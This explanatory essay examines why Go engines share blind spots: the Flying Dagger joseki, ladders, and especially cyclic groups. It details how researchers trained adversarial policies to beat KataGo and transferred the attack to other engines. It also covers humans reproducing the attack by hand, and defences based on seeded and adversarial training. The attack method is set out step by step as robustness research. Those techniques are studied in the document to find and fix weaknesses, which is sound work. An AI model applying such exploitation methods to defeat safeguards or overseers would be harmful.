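The second weakness appears in a long, sharp joseki that can develop in the corner after a 3-3 invasion. It is named after the professional Mi Yuting, and "flying dagger" is a Chinese term for a prepared surprise move. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis* (2021), thinks it may be more complicated than the taisha and the avalanche, two older joseki notorious for their difficulty. He reports that some of its lines are very hard for engines and that some are blind spots unless the engine has had special training. He does not guarantee that his own analysis is correct.

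Tony Wang, who co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, likewise described both the Flying Dagger and ladders as formerly widespread weaknesses in a discussion with Wu. Neither gives error rates for each engine, so the evidence that separate programs misplayed the Flying Dagger is weaker than it is for ladders. The opinion of Wu, KataGo's developer, still carries weight because he trained a network on the joseki and could compare its judgements with those of earlier networks.

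Long joseki are difficult to learn through self-play because an engine seldom reaches the critical positions. If a correct line requires four surprising moves, and the engine plays each one in 1 of 100 opportunities, it will play the whole line once in 100 million attempts. Even if all 20 million of ELF OpenGo's self-play games had reached the start of the joseki, the expected number of complete examples would be 0.2. When the engine leaves the line early, it gets no evidence that the first surprising move is good, so it continues to avoid that move.

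Some of KataGo's self-play games contain a single random opening move, but this would not help much because the difficult lines need several surprising moves in a row.

### Starting self-play from chosen positions

As a remedy, the developers started some self-play games from chosen positions instead of the empty board. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which such games made up 5 to 10 per cent of the training data. The starting positions came from human games and other outside sources. Some included a "hint", a possibly good but unexpected move that the search had to examine more deeply than it would have based on its prior. KataGo then played both sides as usual and learned from the result. Human games influenced which positions it trained on, but the training data still came from self-play.

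This technique, often called seeding, removes most of the unlikely choices. In the example above, if a game starts after the first three surprising moves, the engine has to choose only the fourth. If one game in 1,000 started there, 20 million games would produce about 200 examples instead of 0.2.

Before the Flying Dagger, Wu had already used seeding in KataGo for problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a classic Japanese collection. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, he contacted Thomas Redecker, who had helped to analyse the problem and had publicised that modern engines all failed at it. Wu then trained KataGo for a week on 28 graphics processors, starting about 70 per cent of the self-play games from positions in the problem. The network he started from was already about as strong as ELF OpenGo, so general strength had not been enough to solve the problem.

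KataGo's developers hoped that the new networks handled the Flying Dagger joseki significantly better, though still imperfectly. They also warned that the networks might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play, perhaps because they had to learn more shapes that seldom came up there. Ordinary self-play therefore did little to correct the engine's mistake in the joseki.

The change in training data is good evidence that too little exploration was part of the cause. Seeding gave the network new positions but required no new architecture or objective, and more examples would have done little good if the network could not have represented the right judgements. But the hints also supplied good moves that the search might have missed, so part of the improvement may have come from outside knowledge rather than wider exploration.

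### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 the Flying Dagger appeared in a match between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin was one of the four professionals who had lost every game to ELF OpenGo's prototype. Against KataGo he received a two-stone handicap, placing two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) estimates that the extra stones were worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

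Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls this the first official win by a professional over KataGo, while noting the handicap. Shin then won the third game by 11.5 points and the match by two games to one (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). He had the two extra stones in all three games, though PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, could suggest an even match.

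Shin chose the Flying Dagger in the second game. 羊城晚报 explains that a large joseki fills much of the board early, which leaves the stronger player less room to catch up. Shin said afterwards that the plan had worked in the opening, but that he came under so much pressure in the middlegame that at one point he thought he was losing.

This strategy does not depend on KataGo misjudging the joseki, because a player who starts 17 points ahead benefits from settling a large area even if both sides play it perfectly. The score is not evidence of a misjudgement either, since Shin's lead shrank from about 17 points to 4.5 over the game. A serious opening mistake by KataGo would have increased the lead, although Shin could have lost the gain later. He won the third game, a quiet contest over territory without the Flying Dagger, by a larger margin.

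### What the remedies imply about the causes

Ladders are the better example of a convergent weakness. AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and the early Leela Zero all had trouble with them before any of these engines had learned from another's games. The engines shared a type of network and a training method, and the problem follows from both. The networks had to work out a long chase from local steps, and the search often stopped following the chase too early to correct their errors. A developer could have predicted this without training an engine. DeepMind used outside ladder code in the original AlphaGo, which suggests that its developers expected some difficulty.

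Missing data probably caused the trouble with the Flying Dagger, since extra positions helped. An extra input helped with ladders, but this is weaker evidence that the network design caused that trouble, because it shows only that the network can use the answer once it has it. Leela Zero's 40-block network learned to judge simple ladders without the input, so a convolutional design does not make the task impossible. Seeding self-play with many broken ladders might have worked too.

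According to Wang, the countermeasures for both weaknesses work well enough that nobody can use either one to consistently beat a top program like KataGo. But somebody had to notice each mistake first, and each remedy applied only to that kind of position. KataGo's developers had already added both remedies when other researchers found that it misjudged cyclic groups.

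## The cyclic-group blind spot in KataGo, Leela Zero and other Go engines

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed ring around other stones. Go engines often evaluate such a group as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. The ring tends to be large, so losing it can turn an overwhelming lead into a lost game. Researchers found this error by training a second program to search for weaknesses in KataGo. The same error has since been found in several separate programs, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

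### One game

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues analyse a typical game in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, against an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary opened with odd, weak moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. A strong human player would have liked Black's position too.

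At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. White placed most of its other stones near the edge, and Black took over the centre. From move 74, White began to use the dead stones as bait. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones closed into a ring around them, while White surrounded the ring from outside.

Even dead stones can help capture the group around them. If White needs five more moves to fill the ring's liberties and Black needs six to capture the stones inside, White captures first, even if Black is to move. In this game, Black could still have saved the ring at move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring was lost. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to recover.

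For most of a game like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

### How the adversary learned

The team trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest reliably rated network. They could get this network's output for any position, but the adversary had no access to its weights. The adversary's network had 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40, and started from random weights.

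The training followed AlphaZero's method with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from the positions where it was to move. Its search also treated the two players differently. On its own turns, it chose the move with the largest Q + U, as usual. On KataGo's turns, it drew a move at random from KataGo's policy prior:

a ~ p_KataGo(· | s).

This models KataGo without search, so it underestimates an opponent that looks ahead, but it takes much less compute than running a full KataGo search at every such point in the tree.

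An adversary with random weights would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, which would make learning very slow. The team therefore trained it first against an early KataGo network that played without search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, they switched to a stronger opponent. After reaching the strongest network, they increased its search in steps to 131,072 visits per move, requiring a 75 per cent win rate before each further increase.

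Training the adversary took about a million games and 2,223 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor. The team estimates that KataGo's training had used at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used just under 14 per cent as much computation. A version trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The team had first found a different weakness. An earlier adversary got KataGo to pass when passing would end the game with the adversary ahead. Because the Tromp-Taylor rules don't remove dead stones, KataGo could lose a game that people would say it had won. That adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, but only about 15 per cent when KataGo searched with eight visits. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), some Go players dismissed the first draft of the paper because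 the attack seemed to depend on a quirk of the rules.

The team then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. Gleave recalls that they considered cancelling this run before the adversary's win rate suddenly rose. The new adversary won by capturing large rings of stones, a strategy that does not depend on the scoring rules.

### Its record against KataGo and against people

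The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Blocked | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Blocked | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Allowed | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Allowed | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Allowed | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human with more than about 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

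Extra search helps KataGo. The team's Go expert picked ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also learned to set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with much more search, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with six in games against the weaker setting. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion.

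The adversary plays Go badly. Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. When the team put it on the public server KGS for a month, it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A beginner can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Ordinary ratings cannot represent this loop because they place every player on a single scale.

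The standard measure for this kind of weakness is exploitability, the most that any opponent can gain against a fixed strategy π beyond the result of perfect play:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*.

u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and v* is the correct value, as before. If the players take each colour equally often, v* averages zero. Winning 97.3 per cent of games then gives u = 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. An engine that almost never loses to ordinary opponents can therefore be close to maximally exploitable.

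In Scientific American, Wu calls strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". KataGo's match against Shin Jinseo fits this distinction. In the first game, Shin made a slight mistake at move 90 and then had to try to kill a white group in the centre, but failed. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) describes saving such isolated groups as what engines do best. KataGo's trouble with cyclic groups is therefore much narrower than a general inability to judge surrounded groups.

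### Zero-shot games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The team next tested zero-shot transfer by playing the same adversary against two engines that adversary had never trained against. They used each engine's final network, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. At these settings, both engines won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits per move, so both were probably stronger than any human.

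The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent). With so few wins, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and about 1 to 8 per cent for ELF OpenGo. They overlap, so these games don't show that either engine is more vulnerable than the other.

The project's page *Transfer* lists two of the wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With a komi of 6.5, these are the margins when one player owns all 361 points on the board. The team had switched off resignation, so Leela Zero kept playing long after the game was lost.

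### Wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. Pelrine starts with a small group that the engine is likely to surround, then surrounds the engine's ring. Pelrine must make the capture certain before the engine's evaluation changes, and hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game.

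In a game against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 61. At move 95, Pelrine could have made a safe connecting move but instead began to close off the ring. Pelrine completed the encirclement by move 156. Leela Zero could still have escaped by capturing part of the encirclement, but did not, and resigned at move 199 after losing the ring.

*Human games*, another page of the project, lists the results. Pelrine also beat a newer KataGo network with 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest engine available there at the time. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but JBXKata005 had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine stones, a handicap that would make a professional virtually certain to beat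 anyone.

Nine games is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for a win rate of six in nine is about 30 to 93 per cent. But an amateur would normally expect to win none, and a person can adjust the plan when the engine makes an unexpected move. These games are therefore better evidence of Leela Zero's vulnerability than the adversary's 6.1 per cent win rate. The results against JBXKata005 add little evidence about other engines because it is a customised version of KataGo.

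Wang and colleagues report that other people have reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and SAI. In April 2023, the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it on video against one of the strongest programs (*How to Beat Superhuman AIs*). These reports show that the method can be taught, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds, because players who failed would have had less reason to publish their games.

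### Tests on fixed positions

An attack has to create a ring before it can exploit one. Giving an engine a position that already contains a ring tests its judgement directly, regardless of which moves it would have played earlier.

Wu did this by hand with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of DeepMind's method. He looked at their policy priors and value estimates and found that all three massively misjudged cyclic groups, just as KataGo did. He describes the results in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack.

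Wu's test is the most direct evidence on whether the engines share the error, and the only evidence about MiniGo. However, Wu does not give the positions or the engines' estimates, so readers cannot tell how large the errors were or how much they varied. He also describes only what the networks predicted, so it is unclear how often a long search would have corrected those predictions.

The first evidence for the two commercial Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, came from a video on the website Bilibili. Wang says in the same discussion that it shows both engines and KataGo misjudging various positions with cyclic groups. He warns that this does not prove that anyone could reach such a position against Golaxy or FineArt from an empty board, and says his team had not yet confirmed the results. By July 2023, the team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023),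 listed FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero among the engines with a similar blind spot. It does not list Golaxy, for which the video remains the main evidence.

### The dispute over low transfer rates

An adversary that wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo wins only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent against the other two, which may seem odd if all these engines share the error. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter concluded from the low win rate against Leela Zero that the problem lay mainly in KataGo.

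Wang replied that even 3.5 per cent is far too much for such a weak player. On the Elo scale, an opponent who wins a share p of the games is weaker by

d = 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p).

A win rate of 3.5 per cent corresponds to a rating gap of about 576 points. A player that far below the world's best human at the time, who was rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,250, which Wang says would still be in the top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so a player that won 3.5 per cent of its games against it through ordinary skill would have to be stronger still. Yet Wang, who calls himself a weak amateur, can beat the adversary that achieved this win rate.

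The ratings that Wang and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of how often an ordinary weak player would win. In those ratings, a version of AlphaZero with 800 visits is 2,099 points above GnuGo, an older program that ranks at 10 or 11 kyu on KGS. With that gap, GnuGo would win about one game in 180,000. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but the adversary, which ranked about six kyu below GnuGo, won 13 of 274 games against two engines that were probably at least as strong as this AlphaZero. Wang adds that the adversary won those games by capturing rings. The commenter withdrew the objection.

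This reply shows that the other engines have the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the win rates differ. Wu thinks the main reason is that the adversary had trained only against KataGo and had learned set-ups suited to how KataGo usually plays. The adversary is behind for most of the game, so many different moves would keep KataGo in the lead, and the plan works only if KataGo chooses ones that don't interfere with the ring. Another engine may have the same flaw and still break up the ring because it chooses a different move.

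One experienced player who watched the games noticed that the adversary also blunders after reaching a winning position. KataGo seldom exploits these mistakes, so training against it does little to correct them. A different opponent may exploit them by accident. Human attackers usually close off such chances once they are winning, which may be why Pelrine did so much better than the adversary against Leela Zero.

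The adversary had another disadvantage in this test, because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies while Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo chose the moves. Wrong predictions made it lose games even against KataGo. In four of ten losses that the team examined, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or a move later, but let KataGo save it. In some of these games, it delayed because its search predicted that KataGo would not defend.

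Partway through its training, the adversary won more often against later KataGo networks than against a very early one. At that stage it was attacking large groups with few liberties, only some of which were rings. The team's Go expert suspected that the early network made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, and that some of them happened to save the group even though the network had not recognised the trap.

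Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would also win consistently. Training one would be the best test of this explanation. If its win rate stayed low after similar effort, the other engines would have a milder form of the flaw. The published transfer rates are not enough to determine this. A win rate of 6.1 per cent gives u = −0.88, which is less than perfect play would achieve, so it sets no useful lower limit on Leela Zero's exploitability.

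### How strong the evidence is for each engine

| Engine | Evidence of the error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Thousands of games against the adversary; many wins by hand | Very strong |
| Leela Zero | 8 adversary wins in 132 games; Pelrine's wins; Wu's positions | Strong |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 adversary wins in 142 games; Wu's positions; reported success by hand | Strong |
| MiniGo | Wu's positions | Moderate |
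| SAI | Reported success by hand | Moderate |
| FineArt | Positions in a video; reported success by hand | Moderate |
| Golaxy | Positions in a video | Weak |

The attack used Leela Zero's final network, which came after the training on ELF OpenGo's games, so its agreement with ELF OpenGo is weaker evidence of independent convergence than it may appear from the table. A network from before May 2018 would be a better test. FineArt and Golaxy could also have learned from another engine's games.

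The most informative comparison is between KataGo, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All three misjudge cyclic groups. Training on borrowed games cannot explain this, but the engines' shared design or training method might.

### A separate exploit of AlphaZero

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind had also trained a program to beat an AlphaZero-type Go engine, as they describe in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Like Wang's team, they let the attacker's search use the opponent's policy and gradually gave the opponent more search. They wanted to estimate how exploitable an agent is in games too large for an exact calculation.

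They attacked a private replica of AlphaZero that, they told Wang's team, had been trained with the original code. The attacker won 90 per cent of its games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when the replica used 800 visits. The replica's strength at 800 visits is uncertain because it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs and with the former champion Lee Sedol. These comparisons placed it anywhere from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans.

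It was probably a different flaw. An earlier version of the DeepMind paper includes the final position of one game, and a member of Wang's team thought it did not look like the result of capturing a large ring. That version attributes the exploit to a glitch in how the engine evaluated passing near the end of the game, which sounds much more like the first weakness Wang's team found in KataGo. Without the full games, this is only an inference from one position and a short description.

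The replica may also misjudge rings. Wang's team found the ring attack only after they had blocked the easier passing attack, and the DeepMind attacker may have won by an easier method too. That attacker's success supports the general claim that AlphaZero's method produces strong but exploitable Go engines, but it does not show that AlphaZero misjudges cyclic groups.

### Ke Jie's statement

Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, discussed this kind of attack on a livestream in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said that people could now beat the strongest engines by pretending to play like an idiot. He said researchers had first used a very weak program against a strong one and then found that humans could do the same. The human makes messy moves, and the engine follows along and gradually loses. He said this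 worked even when the human gave the engine nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017.

The report doesn't mention rings or name the engines Ke had in mind, but the weak program and the nine-stone handicap closely match the work of Wang's team and Pelrine. His statement shows that a leading professional considers the attack real and still useful. It is weak evidence about any particular engine because it comes without games or results. His claim about AlphaGo is a guess, since nobody has publicly tested that program for this error.

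His claim that top engines remained beatable is plausible, even though KataGo had been training on ring positions since December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that later KataGo networks with this training and a new transformer-based engine still lost to cyclic attacks.

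## Why the Go engines share the cyclic-group error

KataGo, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudge large rings of stones, and they cannot have picked up this error from borrowed training games. Wu proposed the most detailed explanation in early 2023, in the online discussion of the attack. He thinks the networks count liberties in a way that works for almost every group but fails when the group closes into a ring.

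### Counting from stone to stone

Liberties, the empty points around a group, decide capturing races, in which each side tries to capture the other's group before losing its own. A person can count liberties one by one. A convolutional network has difficulty counting them for the same reason it has difficulty with ladders. Information travels only one point per layer, so the count for a long group has to build up over many layers.

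Wu suggests that the network passes running totals of liberties along the group. If the total arriving at a stone from the east is 3 and the point north of the stone is empty, the total passed on to the west is 4. Other totals travel in the opposite direction, and adding the totals from both sides to the stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole group.

Take a group of stones in a single line, and let e_i be the number of liberties that stone i adds, counting each empty point only once. After t layers, the totals arriving at stone i from the two sides are

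R_i(t) = e_{i−1} + R_{i−1}(t−1) and L_i(t) = e_{i+1} + L_{i+1}(t−1).

Both start at zero. The estimate at stone i is

T_i(t) = e_i + R_i(t) + L_i(t).

The totals stop growing once they include the last stone at each end, and T_i is then correct. The method also works for a group with branches, because every branch has an end.

A ring of stones has no end, so totals passed around it in both directions can count the same liberties twice. For example, a ring of 16 stones around the edge of a 5 by 5 square might have 6 liberties in all. For a stone with no liberties of its own, the clockwise total includes the other 15 stones after 15 layers and comes to 6. The anticlockwise total also comes to 6, so the estimate is 0 + 6 + 6 = 12, twice the true number. If the totals go round again, the estimate reaches 24 after 31 layers. A 40-block network has about 80 layers, enough for several circuits.

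The count for this ring is about right at the eighth layer, so stopping there would fix it. But a straight line of 16 stones needs 15 layers to carry information about the first stone's liberties to the last. To get both right, the network must recognise the ring or keep track of which stones a total already includes.

Counting 12 liberties instead of 6 can lose the game. If the opponent needs six moves to capture the ring and the engine needs six to capture the stones inside it, the engine must start now to win the race. But if it counts 12 liberties, playing elsewhere first looks safe.

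This example simplifies what happens in KataGo, whose input already marks stones with one, two or three liberties. Wu's explanation therefore applies most directly to groups with more than three. But KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the input should already show that the ring is short of liberties. KataGo is probably making some other error besides miscounting liberties.

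### Wu's evidence

Wu tested the role of the ring by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He broke the ring at a point where black and white stones cross diagonally, so that the stones inside remained surrounded. The misjudgement disappeared, whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. One commenter had objected that KataGo solves simpler problems where a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, because those problems contain no large ring.

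The edits are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice.

Wu also suggested why training doesn't correct the error. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games. In professional Go, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news. The simple method of counting is therefore almost always good enough, and a better one would take up capacity that the network can use for more common problems. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they span only a few layers of the network and are extremely common.

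Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the combination of convolutional networks and scarce data is the main reason for the error, even if he has some details wrong.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* adds some evidence from KataGo's internal activations. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. They then gave the closed ring to a later KataGo network trained on such positions. The extra training had changed those channels in much the same way as opening the ring did.

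These channels are probably involved in the error, but the comparison does not show what they compute. A more direct test would be to train a probe to count the liberties of ordinary groups and then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, its counts for the rings should be too high.

Wu is less specific in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He describes a second rule that fails on rings. An eye is usually false (its owner may eventually have to fill it) if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, two eyes look false by this rule, but the group is alive because the stones beside each eye connect around the ring.

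The false-eye rule would make a network classify a living ring as dead. In the attack, the engine makes the opposite mistake and treats a ring that is about to die as safe, so this rule cannot replace the liberty count as an explanation. But both rules rely on local information and fail when distant parts of a group connect.

### A transformer with the same blind spot

If convolution causes the error, a network without it should do better. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would. Tseng and colleagues trained one to find out. Their network divides the board into squares of 2 by 2 points, and each layer can combine information from squares anywhere on the board, so information about liberties does not have to pass from stone to stone.

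Their transformer had 16 layers and kept KataGo's inputs, outputs and general training method. The team first trained a 4-layer transformer on its own games. They then trained an 8-layer transformer on those games before it played its own, and started the 16-layer transformer on the games of both smaller ones. None of the games came from KataGo, so the transformer could not have learned the mistake from KataGo's play.

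The team estimates that the final network plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits per move and slightly above that level with 65,536. It also won two of three games against professionals. Wang's original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits, close to its rate against ELF OpenGo. The team then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor. This version won 78 per cent of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, shows a game that Kellin Pelrine, playing by hand, won against the transformer, also by capturing a ring.

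The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board, and after 512 visits it misjudged a ring in an 11 by 11 position that the team constructed. These results are some evidence against the explanation that sixteen layers are too few to analyse a ring that covers much of the board, because a transformer limited in this way should do better on smaller boards. The team leaves open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

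For comparison, the team trained a 10-block convolutional network in a similar way. This network was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary exploits is not unique to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. The convolutional network developed the weakness at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

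A network can therefore have this blind spot without convolution. Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks count, since a transformer might learn a different shortcut that fails on the same positions. But an explanation that covers both kinds of network must rest on something else, such as the rarity of rings, the narrowness of self-play or a more general weakness of deep learning.

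The transformer lost one of its three professional games to Ryan Li after making mistakes in the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo had trained on extra positions to correct that weakness, but the transformer had not. In a rematch, Li agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger, and the transformer won. A new type of network, trained from scratch, had thus repeated two of the older engines' mistakes, as would be expected if both came from gaps in ordinary self-play.

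### Rare rings or narrow self-play

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. As with ladders, the engine's only opponent shares its weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings survive in training games and the network learns to rate them as safe. Its value estimates may be accurate for those games and wrong only against an opponent that can capture the ring.

In theory, self-play can avoid such errors, because some idealised forms of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In one of these, fictitious play, each player finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Go engines instead train mostly against recent versions of themselves, and they search for good moves rather than for the best response to a particular opponent.

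Such training can go wrong in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Go has a loop like this too, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo. This is a counterexample to some researchers' earlier argument that such loops matter less in games like Go as players get stronger.

But an engine can have the blind spot without self-play, as Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, show. They trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players on the server Tygem. One network was entirely convolutional. The other, called ResTNet, replaced three of the ten blocks with transformer blocks. The team tested both on rings from 24 games played by Wang's adversary:

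| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in judging the rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Probability that the attack succeeds | 70.44% | 23.91% |

If the errors are on the usual scale from −1 to +1, a network that rated every position as even would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong, while ResTNet did about as well as if it had rated every position as even. The difference suggests that convolution makes the error worse, although the other transformer shows that the error can occur without it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 24 games.

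In self-play, a ring may get the wrong value because neither player knows how to attack it. Strong humans usually understand rings, so the results of their games should be a more reliable guide to a ring's value. The convolutional network trained on human games still failed, probably because it saw too few examples. But these networks were much smaller and weaker than KataGo, so the same explanation might not fully apply to it.

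Rare patterns also cause errors in positions without rings. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an AlphaZero-like network to guide a program that proves whether a group can live. The network trained on 2.5 million self-play games based on problems from a book, but still misjudged rare patterns, including some that involved sacrificing several stones to capture some in return. The network had only five blocks, so its size may have contributed to these mistakes.

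Rare data and narrow self-play are hard to separate completely as explanations, because the players determine which positions are rare. An opponent that kept looking for weaknesses would make cyclic groups common. Some training methods include such opponents. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, for example, trained against a population of different strategies. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might discover the cyclic attack and remove the weakness automatically, but they did not test this in Go.

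### What training on rings changed

If a lack of examples causes the error, adding examples should reduce it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples.

Within about two months, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically for many of these positions. He took this as evidence that rings had previously occurred in far fewer than a few tenths of a per cent of games. The changes also showed that a convolutional network can learn to judge at least some rings correctly.

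By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website. The adversary then trained for another 1,155 GPU-days on V100s. It learned to build its rings around the middle of one side instead of in a corner, and won 47 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

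Two later KataGo networks also lost most of their games to new adversaries. Against a network from December 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from that attack to the training data, and by May 2024 the adversary's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent. The team then trained the May 2023 adversary for only another 293 GPU-days. The resulting adversary built larger, oblong rings and won 75 per cent of games against the new network at 4,096 visits. The highest win rate the team reports for a retrained adversary against KataGo's seeded networks is 92 per cent.

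The team also tried a more systematic defence on an older KataGo network that had not trained on rings. In each of nine rounds, the network played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved network. By the end, the network could beat every adversary it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which had trained against the finished network, still won more than half its games at 4,096 visits.

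The table compares these retrained adversaries, all of which attack rings:

| Victim | Adversary | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained original | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained from May 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained from May 2023 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
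| Network after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Network after nine rounds | New adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Network after nine rounds | Another new adversary | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

Both defences made KataGo harder to exploit. The undefended network had lost 72 per cent of its games even with 10 million visits, and the two new adversaries at the bottom of the table did poorly once the defended network used 4,096 visits. But each defence worked much better against known attacks than against new ones.

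The new attacks differ mainly in ways that would not matter to a person. In the first of the nine rounds, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring, and in the second it built a very large one there. Later adversaries used kos, in which the players can capture single stones back and forth, and the ninth built a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against almost any of their cyclic attacks by first capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties and no way to escape.

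A network that had learned to count a ring's liberties correctly should not be so sensitive to the shape inside the ring. The results suggest that KataGo learned to judge many kinds of ring correctly without learning a rule that covers them all. KataGo learned to resist the December 2023 attack faster than the original one, so some knowledge carried over.

Wu explains that there are so many cases because rings may differ in size, in the number of liberties, and in whether they have a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and there may be a race with another group outside. Kos add further possibilities. In ordinary capturing races, self-play covers enough of these combinations for the network to become strong. Apparently too little of that learning transfers to rings, so the network has to learn many of the combinations again from few examples.

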